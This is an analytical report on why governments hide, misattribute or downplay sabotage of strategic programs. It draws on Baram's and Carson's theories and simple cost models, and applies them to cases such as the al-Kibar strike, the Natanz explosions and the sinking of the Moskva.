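# Why States Conceal or Downplay Sabotage of Their Strategic Programs

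## What it means for a state to hide an attack

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. A day later Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it knew the cause but would not yet disclose it. On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz, and by the next day Iran was blaming Israel.

Iranian officials eventually described both events as sabotage, which means deliberate damage by hidden means, physical or digital. Sabotage matters most when it hits a strategic program, an effort that a state's security or rank depends on, such as uranium enrichment, nuclear forces, or perhaps now the most advanced artificial intelligence. The state that suffers the sabotage is the target, and the state behind it is the attacker. Targets quite often say nothing, call the damage an accident, or admit an attack but understate the damage, even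 though they have a grievance and might be expected to complain loudly. The puzzle is why a target would help keep the attacker's secret.

Many of the well-documented cases involve nuclear programs, so some background on uranium enrichment is useful. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge is a narrow cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them to make gas rich enough for power-station fuel or, with further enrichment, for a bomb.

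The two explosions at Natanz affected different parts of this process. The 2020 explosion damaged a centrifuge assembly centre, which IranWire describes as an above-ground building containing no radioactive material. The 2021 explosion damaged the power supply of the underground plant where the centrifuges run, according to a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). A reactor gives a government another way to make material for a bomb, because some of the reactor's uranium fuel turns into plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear sites that states declare, and states under its safeguards agreements must declare all their nuclear material.

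### Sabotage, espionage and open attack

Espionage and sabotage are easy to confuse, especially in computer networks, where the same break-in can serve either purpose, but sabotage is harder to hide. A spy copies files and leaves the program running, so a target that finds out can simply keep quiet, because nobody outside has seen anything. A saboteur leaves broken machines and lost production, and after a large explosion, a ruined building that commercial satellites can photograph. To hide the attack, the target then needs another explanation for the damage.

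Saboteurs usually don't claim credit for an attack, so the target has the first chance to describe it publicly. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes clandestine operations, which hide the act during planning and execution, from covert action, which hides the sponsor. Cyber attackers have little choice about hiding the act, since a target with advance warning would fix the vulnerability. Whether to claim credit afterwards is a political decision. The paper argues that attackers are least likely to do so when they don't need the target to change its behaviour, as in espionage or damage to physical infrastructure. Destroying a centrifuge, for example, does its damage whether or not the target gives in to a demand.

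One of the best-known cases of concealment followed an overt air strike. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, which the IAEA later judged "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Both governments then behaved much as governments do after sabotage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's facility profile, *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, records that Israel kept official silence and confirmed the strike only in 2018, while Syria protested quietly about its airspace and otherwise said little. At first, the public learned about the strike chiefly from leaks by American and Israeli officials. Because Israel had made no claim that Syria would have to contradict, Syria was as free to invent an account as a government whose computers had been infected with a virus, so this report treats the strike alongside sabotage.

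### Baram's four responses

In *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (2021), the political scientist Gil Baram lists four choices open to a government after a cyberattack and gives reasons for each.

Under full concealment, the government says nothing and lets the world believe that nothing happened. Baram argues that a government that admits an attack may feel obliged to respond, while silence lets it contain the matter without escalation, meaning a move by either side to more violent or more open conflict. An attacker who believes that nobody has noticed the intrusion may also carry on, which lets the target study its methods and deceive it. Baram adds that a government may want to deny the attacker any glory, or to avoid frightening its own public and then having that fear influence its decisions. Concealment works only if nobody else reveals the attack. Germany could not have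 hidden the phishing of its politicians before the 2021 election, because the security company FireEye had published an account of the hackers, the Ghostwriter group, that April.

When the damage is visible or someone else discloses the attack, a government can still resort to partial concealment. It admits the damage but gives a false or incomplete cause, such as a technical fault. Sommer and Baram point out in *The Blame Game* that even a nationwide blackout can pass for a technical fault. Baram's own example is weak. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The chief of naval operations and a Cyber Command team reported no evidence of a cyberattack, but Baram cites unnamed experts who found human error alone hard to believe. This does not establish concealment, but it illustrates why the method is attractive,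 since outsiders cannot tell an honest report of an accident from a dishonest one.

A government can instead admit the attack and name nobody. It may have completed attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, and still withhold the name because publishing it would expose intelligence sources. Going public first also spares the government the humiliation of having the attacker or a third party reveal the attack, and lets it show that it can deal with one. Singapore did this in July 2018 after intruders stole 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's, from the health care provider SingHealth. The head of its cyber security authority, David Koh, called the attack deliberate and well planned, ruled out casual hackers and criminal gangs, and declined to say more, citing operational security. Some experts had named China as a possible culprit, and Baram suspects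 that Singapore also wanted to protect its trade with China.

The last of the four is publicity with attribution. Baram and Sommer (2019), in *Strategic Decision-Making During Cyber Conflict*, treat naming the attacker as a choice the target faces once it has decided to go public. According to Baram, the target gains influence over what states regard as acceptable conduct. It concedes a weakness, but it also marks the attacker as a violator of norms, shows its skill at detection and gives allies a cause to support. Germany blamed Russian military intelligence for the Ghostwriter phishing in September 2021, and the European Union warned Moscow later that month.

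Baram devised this scheme for network intrusions, and her examples of publicity involve stolen or targeted information, not a wrecked strategic program. The governments in Tehran, Damascus, Moscow and Beijing also face different pressures from the one in Berlin. *Public Secrets* (2023), a study of publicity and secrecy in offensive cyber operations, finds that less democratic countries tend toward public denial. Baram's list of options applies well enough to sabotage, but her reasons for preferring one option to another may not apply as well.

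### Downplaying, a fifth response

Baram's list classifies responses by whether the government admits an attack and whether it names the attacker. A government can tell the truth on both points and still downplay the attack by lying about the damage, as Syria did in 2007. Syrian television broke the news on the morning of the raid. *NK-Syria Nuclear Connection Questionable*, by Crail, quotes its report, which said Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions in deserted areas "without causing any human or material damage". Nine days later, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations insisted that there had been no target. The reactor was already in ruins when the television report aired, yet Baram's list would count that report as publicity with attribution, the most open response of all. The list needs another category to separate Syria's response in 2007 from Germany's in 2021.

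Digital damage is especially easy to downplay. In April 2011 the head of Iran's Passive Defense Organization said a virus nicknamed "Stars" had caused "minor damage", and in October 2018 Iranian officials claimed to have stopped a new generation of Stuxnet, the virus that had destroyed centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. USIP lists both claims, which outsiders have little means of checking. Damage to a building is harder to downplay. After the July 2020 explosion, according to DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran’s disinformation apparatus* (2020), state-affiliated media called the damage minor; officials later conceded a delay of several months in making advanced centrifuges, while outside experts put the setback at one or two years. Not every early understatement is a lie, because a government may not know the extent of the damage on the first day.

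### Hidden from whom?

A government that conceals an attack conceals it from somebody, and the audiences differ a good deal in what they already know.

The public at home usually knows the least. A government can hide the whole event from them or only part of it, such as the attacker's name. Baram's worries about fear and pressure to respond mostly concern this public.

An attacker knows that it attacked, but it may not know whether the target has noticed or how much damage the attack did. Its effort to find out is called damage assessment. The target can hide both things from the attacker while openly discussing the attack.

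Allies may already know what the state is hiding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026), North Korea built the al-Kibar reactor, so it had its own reasons to be discreet. Five days after the raid, North Korea condemned Israel's incursion, offered Syria its full support, and dismissed the talk of nuclear cooperation as "preposterous misinformation". Other allies are an audience the state wants to persuade, as the European Union was for Germany.

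Inspectors can give a state a strong reason to hide an attack on an undeclared site, but they matter much less when they already monitor the site. Syria had never declared its reactor, so acknowledging the loss would have meant admitting a breach of its obligations. Before the IAEA's only visit to the site, in June 2008, the Syrians bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. They told the agency that the destroyed building had served a conventional military purpose, and suggested that traces of uranium there had come from Israeli munitions. Natanz, by contrast, was a declared site that inspectors already monitored. The IAEA announced on 3 July 2020 that its safeguards work there would continue, according to the Arms Control Association. In April 2021 Iran used the inspectors' presence to support its complaint. In a letter to the UN Secretary-General,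 which USIP reproduces, Iran stressed that the plant had been under IAEA safeguards, and the foreign minister called an attack on such a place nuclear terrorism and a war crime.

The state must also decide what to tell the program's own engineers, who have to repair the damage. If their superiors pass off sabotage as a fault, the engineers will look for a fault. But an explosion inside a guarded site raises the suspicion that someone on the staff helped, which gives the security services a reason to keep their findings from the engineers who could use them.

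One statement can inform some of these audiences and deceive others. A few weeks after the 2007 strike, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building that was still under construction and had nobody in it. He added that Syria would not retaliate militarily but might do so in other ways (quoted in Israel National News). Syrian viewers heard that the loss was trifling. The IAEA, which had a right to know of any reactor, received a false account. The Israeli government knew what it had bombed, so it could disregard Assad's description of the building and still use what he said about retaliation, which was the information it needed.

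Press TV's *Cause of incident at Natanz nuclear site identified* (2020) reports Iran's announcement of 3 July 2020, which can also be read in several ways. Ordinary Iranians learned that an explanation existed and that Iran was withholding it, citing "security considerations". Whoever had planted the bomb could take the announcement as a warning that Iran knew, or as a bluff. Outsiders cannot tell which it was. Poznansky and Perkoski similarly argue that when an attacker acknowledges an attack only in private, outsiders cannot distinguish real ignorance from feigned ignorance.

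### How official accounts change

Official accounts also change over time, as they did after three attacks on nuclear sites. Syria's original account lasted longest. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors into the sites. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the resulting IAEA report, which found that the former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The agency still qualified its finding on the reactor itself with "very likely", according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The findings could not embarrass the new authorities, and Jairoudieh's *Syria* (2026), a dispatch for the state news agency SANA published nineteen years after the attack, relays them without dispute and blames "the ousted regime".

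Iran acknowledged sabotage faster. Radio Farda's *Iran Admits June Explosion At Nuclear Facility Was 'Sabotage'* reported that Iran confirmed sabotage in the 2020 case on 23 August. Two weeks later, IRNA's *AEOI Spokesman* (2020) reported that the culprits had been identified, but did not name them. In 2021, Iran went from calling the Natanz power failure an "accident" (Janes, *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected*) to accusing Israel of sabotage (DW, *Iran blames Israel for 'sabotage' at Natanz nuclear site*, 2021) in about a day.

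| Attack | Site | Official account in the first days | Later official account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 6 September 2007 | Undeclared reactor under construction | Israeli aircraft dropped munitions in deserted areas; no damage | September 2026: a new government accepts the IAEA's findings and blames the ousted regime | Crail; Jairoudieh |
| Natanz, Iran, 2 July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly building | Cause known, but withheld for security reasons | September 2020: sabotage; culprits identified but not named | Press TV; IRNA |
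| Natanz, Iran, 11 April 2021 | Power supply of the underground enrichment plant | An "accident" in the electricity network | 12 April 2021: sabotage by Israel, and "nuclear terrorism" | Janes; DW |

### Five explanations

A government may stay silent about an attack to avoid having to retaliate, which is the usual reading of Syria's conduct in 2007. It may want to protect its standing at home, a motive that fits Russia under Ukrainian attack, or to keep the attacker from learning what the attack achieved, a concern for Iran after the strikes of 2025. Sometimes a government has nothing to conceal because it does not know what happened, as may have been true of Iran for part of the Stuxnet attack. Governments may also end their silence because naming the attacker can serve them better, as China seems to have concluded when it began making public accusations.

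## The view that silence spares a government from having to retaliate

Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years during the Korean War, and neither government told the public. The Soviet Union had entered the fighting covertly, so its silence is expected. The American silence is harder to explain, because the United States could have exposed an enemy that was shooting at its airmen. Arbitter (2020), in a book review for *Small Wars Journal*, notes that American officials knew about the Soviet pilots and worked to keep their involvement secret. According to Lawfare, Washington kept the secret until it declassified its intelligence documents about half a century later.

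In his article on Korea, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and his book *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets because both fear being dragged into a bigger war. In his view, an attack that nobody has admitted creates no public demand for revenge, so the target's leader can let it pass if he or she does not want war.

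### How publicity forces a leader's hand

Carson's argument depends on a gap between what leaders want and what their publics might demand. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, an academic discussion of the book, describes the danger that hawkish publics and other domestic actors might push for more offensive action even at the risk of catastrophic war. If they learn of an attack, the leader must either fight or look weak, so keeping the attack secret leaves him free to decide for himself. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, adds that silence avoids stirring up hawks on the other side, so both leaderships keep some freedom of action.

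A target that has plainly noticed an attack but chooses not to publicise it also shows the attacker that it wants to keep the conflict limited. An attacker shows the same by not boasting. Shulsky regards this tacit bargaining as the book's key contribution.

Silence can serve this purpose even when the secret is poorly kept. Preble, writing about American aid to the Afghan rebels in the 1980s, cites Carson's view that most attempts at concealment fail, in the sense that the warring parties and their supporters know who is involved. The secrecy mostly affects the public, but it can still reduce the pressure to escalate, because a government that has not officially acknowledged an attack does not have to announce how it will respond.

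Carson's cases differ somewhat from sabotage. He studied the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and according to the Hudson Institute's review, *Secret Wars*, his theory applies to limited wars, in which outside powers hold back some of their capabilities. Saboteurs often strike in peacetime, and the target may have lost a project that took years to build. The theory also assumes that both sides fear escalation. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson*, Carson says both adversaries cared enough about avoiding forced or unwanted escalation to cooperate in hiding events. An attacker that wants public credit has no such reason to cooperate.

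### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when silence is worth the risk. Suppose that retaliating would do a leader 10 units of harm, mostly through the damage and danger of a war. Openly backing down would do him 14 units of harm, because his supporters would hold it against him. If he hides the attack and people find out, the lie adds 4 units to the harm from whatever he does next.

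If the attack is public from the start, the leader loses 10 by retaliating and 14 by backing down, so he retaliates, although he would much rather not fight. If he hides the attack and the secret holds, he loses nothing. If the secret comes out, he must choose again, but now he loses 14 (10 + 4) by retaliating and 18 (14 + 4) by backing down, so he retaliates.

If the secret comes out with probability *q*, hiding the attack has an expected loss of 14*q*, while going public has a certain loss of 10. Silence is therefore better when *q* is below 10/14, or about 0.71. So a leader may sensibly hide an attack even if exposure is somewhat more likely than not.

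More generally, if retaliation does a leader *R* units of harm and being caught in the lie adds *L*, silence is better when the chance of exposure, *q*, is below *R*/(*R* + *L*), provided that backing down would be worse than retaliating. A leader who dreads war will therefore accept a higher risk of exposure. With *L* at 4, raising *R* from 10 to 30 raises the threshold to about 0.88, as long as backing down is still worse. Lowering *R* to 2 reduces the threshold to about 0.33.

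That formula leaves out the penalty for openly backing down, but the result depends on it. If the penalty were only 3, the leader could announce the attack, do nothing and lose 3. He would lose 7 if he lied and was exposed, so silence would be worthwhile only when *q* was below 3/7, or about 0.43. Hiding an attack is most useful to a leader who has raised his own penalty for restraint, for example by promising to fight.

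The attacker strongly influences *q*. The target has a chance of keeping the sabotage secret only if the attacker does not announce it.

### The strike on al-Kibar

By September 2007, Bashar al-Assad had made it harder for himself to show restraint toward Israel. *An Israeli Watershed* (Zisser, 2008) describes how Assad claimed a share of Hezbollah's victory after the Lebanese movement's war with Israel in the summer of 2006, and threatened to use "resistance" to recover the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. Syrian officials and state newspapers repeated the threat for months. Syria had Scud missiles that could reach all of Israel, both armies were preparing for war, and analysts worried that a small incident might start one.

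Assad does not seem to have wanted that war. The Christian Science Monitor's *In raid's wake, Syria turns defensive* reports that Syria had shown interest in a deal over the Golan in the months before the strike. It quotes Mehdi Dakhlallah, a former information minister, as saying "we win with peace, we lose with war".

Seven Israeli warplanes destroyed the building at al-Kibar at dawn on 6 September 2007. Israel said nothing and stopped its own press from reporting the raid, while the Bush administration ordered American officials not to discuss it. Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, contrast this silence with Israel's conduct in 1981. Two days after Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor that year, Prime Minister Menachem Begin took full responsibility at a press conference.

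Zisser suggests that Israel may have stayed silent to avoid humiliating Assad so badly that he would have to respond. JCFA's *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* (2018), a commentary by the Israeli broadcaster Yoni Ben Menachem, treats this as Israeli policy. In his account, Israel's vagueness let Assad "keep his dignity", and Assad never responded militarily. This almost exactly matches the cooperation between enemies that Carson describes, but Zisser and Ben Menachem are interpreting Israel's motives, and neither cites an official statement of them.

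Israel also had a diplomatic reason to keep quiet. After Begin's press conference in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and Washington suspended deliveries of F-16 aircraft for two months. After the 2007 raid almost nobody complained, and Spector and Cohen found that no Arab government even commented. Israel's silence cannot fully explain this, because governments stayed quiet even after the United States revealed what Israel had bombed. Syria also had few friends in the region, and some of its neighbours were probably relieved.

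Syria broke the news itself, and its military spokesman claimed that air defences had driven the aircraft off. Zisser writes that Assad may have preferred not to wait for an Israeli announcement. On 17 September the foreign minister, Walid Muallem, denied that the aircraft had attacked any target in Syria.

Assad abandoned that version in his BBC interview of 1 October, when he spoke of an unused military building. He would not say why Israel would send aircraft to bomb something of no value. He said he was not retaliating militarily because that would mean "acting in accord with the Israeli agenda". The Arms Control Association's *Clues Emerge Surrounding Airstrike in Syria* (2007) records that Israel's military censor allowed the country's media to report the following day that aircraft had attacked a military target deep inside Syria. The censor did not allow them to identify the target,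 and Israel gave no further details until 2018.

While Assad was describing a worthless building, his government was already clearing away its remains, with North Korean help according to the CIA.

### The secret comes out

The *New York Times* reported on 14 October 2007 that American and Israeli analysts believed the target was a reactor. On 24 April 2008 the CIA released a 12-minute video and gave an extensive briefing. According to NTI, American officials showed Congress photographs taken at ground level before the strike. They show what look like reactor components, as well as extra outer walls that hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

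The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. They had found no plant for making the reactor's fuel or for extracting plutonium from it after use. Syria denied everything and pointed to American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

Four days after the briefing, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in Geneva. Under this treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA inspections. Syria's official statement criticised Israel over nuclear weapons but did not mention the strike, even though the United States had publicly confirmed it. A complaint about the strike would have fitted easily into the speech and reached a large international audience.

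In November 2008 the IAEA reported that samples from its June visit contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed uranium, and the following February it said Israeli munitions were unlikely to be the source. Syria argued that its safeguards agreement did not cover a conventional military building, but the agency replied that the agreement gave no such exemption. Syria refused visits to related sites and, after August 2009, stopped answering the agency's letters on the subject. In June 2011, a few weeks after the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

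Israel officially claimed the strike on 21 March 2018. Siryoti (2018), in *Arab leaders mum after Israel claims Syrian reactor strike*, reported that officials in Syria and other Arab countries were still silent that afternoon. A senior Egyptian official told him that any statement would harm the interests of Arab leaders. Ben Menachem, writing the same day, doubted that Assad would react.

### What Syria has admitted since Assad

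Assad's government made a small concession to the IAEA in its last year. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (2025) dates the start of the clarification process to 2024, when the agency gained access to three sites related to al-Kibar. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) reports that samples from that period indicated uranium, but it places the visit at al-Kibar itself. That is probably a mistake, since Fayez and Dincel's *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time* (2026) describes the August 2026 visit as the agency's first to al-Kibar since 2008.

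The government that replaced Assad promised the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency to declare nuclear material it had found at a previously undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, visited the following month and watched Syrian crews excavating the ruins at al-Kibar. In the joint statement from the visit, Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, stressed that Syria had "acted on its own initiative" in telling the agency (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

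The material was about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). Inspectors also saw sites for making and storing fuel, and others for planned reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Digging at al-Kibar had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency found "consistent with a nuclear reactor", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Murphy (2026) reports Grossi's view that the reactor was nearly complete and of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons. The CIA could not find the fuel plant or the plans for reprocessing in 2008.

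The IAEA's board closed the case on 9 September 2026 and declared Syria no longer in breach, Reuters reported. Some of the history is still missing, and Britain asked in its statement to the board for further updates on where the uranium came from.

Al-Shaibani called the material the fallen regime's "nuclear legacy" and said that it did not reflect the new state's policy, according to the Turkish news agency report by Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet (2026). At the same press conference, he strongly condemned an Israeli attack on the Abu al-Duhur airfield. The joint statement with the IAEA did not similarly condemn the 2007 strike, and SANA's report on the statement (2026) covers the excavation at the bombed site without mentioning who bombed it.

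### Fear of war or fear of exposure

Either a wish to avoid war or a wish to hide the reactor could explain everything Syria did in September 2007. Grossi evidently leans towards the second explanation for the old government's secrecy in general. "They didn't want the world to know what they were doing," he told reporters, in Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). He was speaking about the program, though, and a government can hide a program for one reason and play down an air strike for another.

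The worked example can be extended to show why silence alone doesn't prove that a government wanted to avoid retaliating. If telling the truth about the attack would also reveal an illegal reactor, at an invented further loss of 6, the leader loses 16 by going public and 20 if a lie fails. Silence is then better when *q* is below 0.8, so the secret program has made it more attractive. But even if nobody in the country wanted revenge, he would lose 6 by going public and 10 if a lie failed, and would still prefer silence whenever *q* is below 0.6.

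The explanations do not fit the later years equally well. A wish to avoid war does not explain Syria's haste to clear the site, since ruins in a remote desert were unlikely to inflame the Syrian public but were evidence for inspectors. It also does not explain the omission at Geneva. By then Assad had admitted an attack and ruled out an immediate military reply, so a diplomatic protest would not have committed him to a war. Spector and Cohen explain the omission by noting that a protest would have drawn attention to the reactor.

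The best evidence for this reading is that Assad's government kept to its story for years after the risk of a war over al-Kibar had passed. Public anger over a bombed building fades, but a breach of a safeguards agreement stands until it is resolved. The uranium found in 2026 suggests a further motive. Honest answers about the reactor would have led inspectors to ask where its fuel was, and Syria had tons of it. This motive is an inference, because nobody has yet shown publicly where that fuel was stored in 2007 or 2008.

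The two attacks on declared sites discussed earlier also fit this account. Iraq had declared Osiraq, and the IAEA monitored it. The Security Council's resolution recognised Iraq's right to "appropriate redress". Iran, whose enrichment plant at Natanz was under safeguards, complained loudly to the United Nations in 2021. A state with a declared facility can gain from drawing international attention to an attack, whereas Syria could expect to be investigated itself.

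The need to hide an undeclared reactor does not explain why Syria did not retaliate. Assad had already accused Israel of violating Syrian airspace, and he could have launched missiles in reply without mentioning the reactor at al-Kibar. His remark about the Israeli agenda and Syria's attendance at the Annapolis peace conference that November suggest that he did not want to fight. The claim that air defences had chased the aircraft away also makes more sense as a message to a public that had heard a year of threats, since it gave Syrians a small success to set against the intrusion. If Assad had only wanted to hide the reactor, he would more naturally have begun by saying nothing, unless he expected Israel to speak first.

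Carson's argument nonetheless needs some adjustment to fit the case. Syria announced the attack but concealed the damage, and later admitted the damage while concealing what the building was. Each lie made the loss seem too small to fight over. According to JCFA, Assad had also hidden the project from nearly all of Syria's senior officers. If so, even the generals who might have pressed for revenge may not have known that the country had lost a reactor. Downplaying the loss could then have the effect that Carson attributes to silence, keeping it easy for the government to back down even after the attack was public.

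Failing to retaliate did some harm to Assad's standing. Zisser thought it exposed his threats as empty to Syrians and to other Arab states, and some of his lies may have served his prestige at home. But the leader in the worked example retaliates once he is caught hiding an attack, and Assad did not. In October 2007 he said publicly that the strike had hit an empty building. The following April the CIA told the public that the target was a reactor, and Syria still launched no military reply. Either the denials continued to protect him, or an authoritarian ruler never faced as much pressure for revenge as the theory assumes. The Al-Kibar case cannot show which, and survey experiments on official denials test the point more directly.

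The new government's openness does not show which explanation is right either, because both motives for silence had gone by 2026. Nobody still expected Syria to avenge a strike from 2007, and the new leaders had no reason to protect Assad's reactor. The years from 2008 to 2024 are more informative. The danger of a war over the strike had faded by then, but the danger of exposure remained, and Syria kept lying. Fear of exposure therefore explains more of Syria's conduct than fear of having to retaliate. Carson's argument is strongest for the first few weeks, when Israel and Syria each avoided the statements most likely to start a war.

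## The view that silence protects a government's standing at home

Russia had been at war with Ukraine for seven weeks when the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of its Black Sea Fleet, sank on 14 April 2022. Ukraine said it had hit the ship with missiles, while Russia's Defence Ministry blamed a fire. Carson's theory does not explain Russia's account very well. Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so its leaders did not need silence to avoid a fight.

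Russian officials may have wanted to protect their standing at home. A government that justifies its rule by its strength can lose more from looking vulnerable than from the damage itself, so it will choose the least embarrassing account that people might accept. A fire, which suggests a careless crew, is less embarrassing than a missile strike, which suggests that a weaker enemy beat Russia's defences.

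Suppose, again with invented numbers, that admitting a successful attack does a government 10 units of harm and admitting an accident does it 4. If people discover that the accident was a lie, the government suffers the 10 and another 4 for lying. If the probability of exposure is *q*, falsely claiming an accident does an expected 4 + 10*q* units of harm, which is less than admitting the attack when *q* is below 0.6. If an accident would do 8 units of harm, perhaps because there have been several already, the threshold drops to about 0.33. A government should therefore claim an accident mainly when few people at home could see the real cause, and it should use the excuse sparingly.

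### Saving face in the Gulf

Abramson and Baram (2024), in *Saving face in the cyberspace*, examined what governments say when they can no longer hide an attack. They used Arabic terms for hacking and electronic attack to search Arabic-language sources, including ministries' statements and newspaper reports, from around the dates when cyber intrusions against Gulf states became public. The United Arab Emirates is not among the targets because none of its incidents met the study's criteria.

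The study identifies three face-saving strategies. A government can diminish the attack by presenting the damage as small, compliment itself on how well it coped, or accuse the attacker of wrongdoing. Governments adapted these strategies when intruders leaked or faked information, because they had to deal with the information as well as the break-in.

In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. Aramco admitted that the virus had affected 30,000 computers, but stressed that oil production had continued and announced that it had restored its main network. Saudi water officials went further in March 2017, saying that a later version of Shamoon had not affected them at all and that they had shut down their systems only as a precaution.

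In May 2017, hackers used Qatar's state news agency to publish fake remarks that supported Israel and Iran and criticised Saudi Arabia and the United States. The government could not treat this as a minor technical matter, because its neighbours took the remarks seriously. Doha News' *Qatar scrambles to contain political fallout after hack attack* reported that the government denied the remarks and promised to prosecute those responsible, and that its foreign ministry called the attack a "shameful cybercrime". When WikiLeaks published more than 60,000 Saudi diplomatic cables in June 2015, much of the effort to play them down came from outside the government. *How leaked Saudi documents might really matter* (Lynch, 2015) describes how elites sympathetic to Saudi Arabia rushed to declare the cables unimportant.

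Abramson and Baram also distinguish embarrassment, which comes from failing in a particular situation, from humiliation, which someone else inflicts. This helps explain why a government might rather confess to an accident than to sabotage. The study does not measure whether any of the three strategies worked. It covers only intrusions that became public, so it cannot show how often Gulf governments successfully hid one.

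### The sinking of the *Moskva*

The Russian Defence Ministry revised its account of the *Moskva* several times within a day. It first said that a fire had set off ammunition on board, that the crew had left the ship, and that the cause of the fire was still "being established", according to Meduza's *Towed to port* (2022). It also claimed that the ship was afloat and its main missile armament undamaged. La Prensa Latina noted that the ministry had not mentioned a Ukrainian attack. That evening the ministry said that hull damage had made the ship unstable and that it had sunk in heavy seas on the way to port, according to TASS's *Moskva cruiser sank while being towed in a storm*.

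Outsiders had a better account almost immediately. On 13 April, Ukraine claimed to have hit the ship with two Neptune anti-ship missiles, and an American defence official confirmed it two days later. Within a week of the sinking, the exiled Russian outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe published a report on the casualties, *A lot of people were injured, many lost their limbs* (2022).

The ministry at first reported one dead and 27 missing. UNN's *Russian court recognized that 20 people died during the attack* reports that a court later declared 17 of the sailors dead, while journalists at Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service identified 22 dead by name. The official version of the cause stood until 22 January 2026, when a Moscow military court sentenced a Ukrainian naval officer, Andriy Shubin, to life imprisonment in absentia for ordering the strike. In its press release, the court attributed the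 sinking to missiles for the first time. It then deleted the release, as Mediazona's *Battleship in court* (2026) reported the same day.

Mediazona's *20 KIA, 8 MIA* (2026) reports that the court put the toll at 20 dead and eight missing. The ministry had given the same total of 28 in 2022, so it had counted its losses correctly but listed nearly all of them as missing, which made the disaster look less deadly.

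The court's admission supports the prestige explanation, because it came when Russia finally had a use for it, almost four years after the sinking. The court convicted Shubin of "international terrorism", which it could hardly have done while maintaining that the ship had caught fire by itself. The press release did not stay online, so somebody evidently still found the admission awkward. The Moscow Times' *Military court admits Ukrainian missile strike sank Moskva cruiser* (2026) calls the sinking a major embarrassment for the military. Ukraine had destroyed the ship that led Russia's fleet despite having almost no navy of its own.

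The ministry may not have known the cause during the first hours. That would excuse its statement that the cause was "being established", but not leaving the story of the fire uncorrected for years.

### Saki, Engels and the warning radars

Russia's defence ministry again blamed an accident when explosions shook the Saki air base in occupied Crimea on 9 August 2022. It said that several aviation munitions had detonated and that no aircraft were damaged. Holidaymakers on nearby beaches filmed the smoke. Commercial satellite images published the next day showed the wrecks of at least seven aircraft, which discredited the ministry's claim about the damage outside Russia. Ukraine's air force counted nine destroyed aircraft, but Ukraine did not openly claim the attack until its commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, did so in September.

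On 16 August 2022 an ammunition depot blew up near the village of Maiske, also in Crimea. This time the Defence Ministry called it sabotage within hours. The ministry may have had better evidence, but the change also fits the worked example. Claiming a second accidental explosion in a week would have been hard to believe and would have made the army look incompetent.

Engels, about 600 kilometres from the front line, is one of the main bases for Russia's strategic bombers, including the Tu-95, which can carry nuclear weapons. On 5 December 2022 Ukrainian drones attacked Engels and another base, Dyagilevo, near Ryazan. Russia's defence ministry admitted the attack the same day, saying that air defences had shot the drones down and that falling wreckage had killed three technicians and slightly damaged two aircraft. Telegrafi's *Dronët ukrainas godasin bazën ajrore ruse Engels, digjet një kompleks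 ushtarak* (2026) says that the attack reportedly damaged two Tu-95s at Engels alone. The ministry was thus open about the attacker and the deaths, but presented the damage as an unlucky result of a successful defence.

Russia was much quieter about the radars that warn it of incoming nuclear missiles. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck one of these radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, and days later attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir. The Defence Ministry did not publicly acknowledge the Armavir attack, but Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former head of the space agency, confirmed it. He blamed the United States and warned of a collapse of nuclear security.

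### Operation Spiderweb

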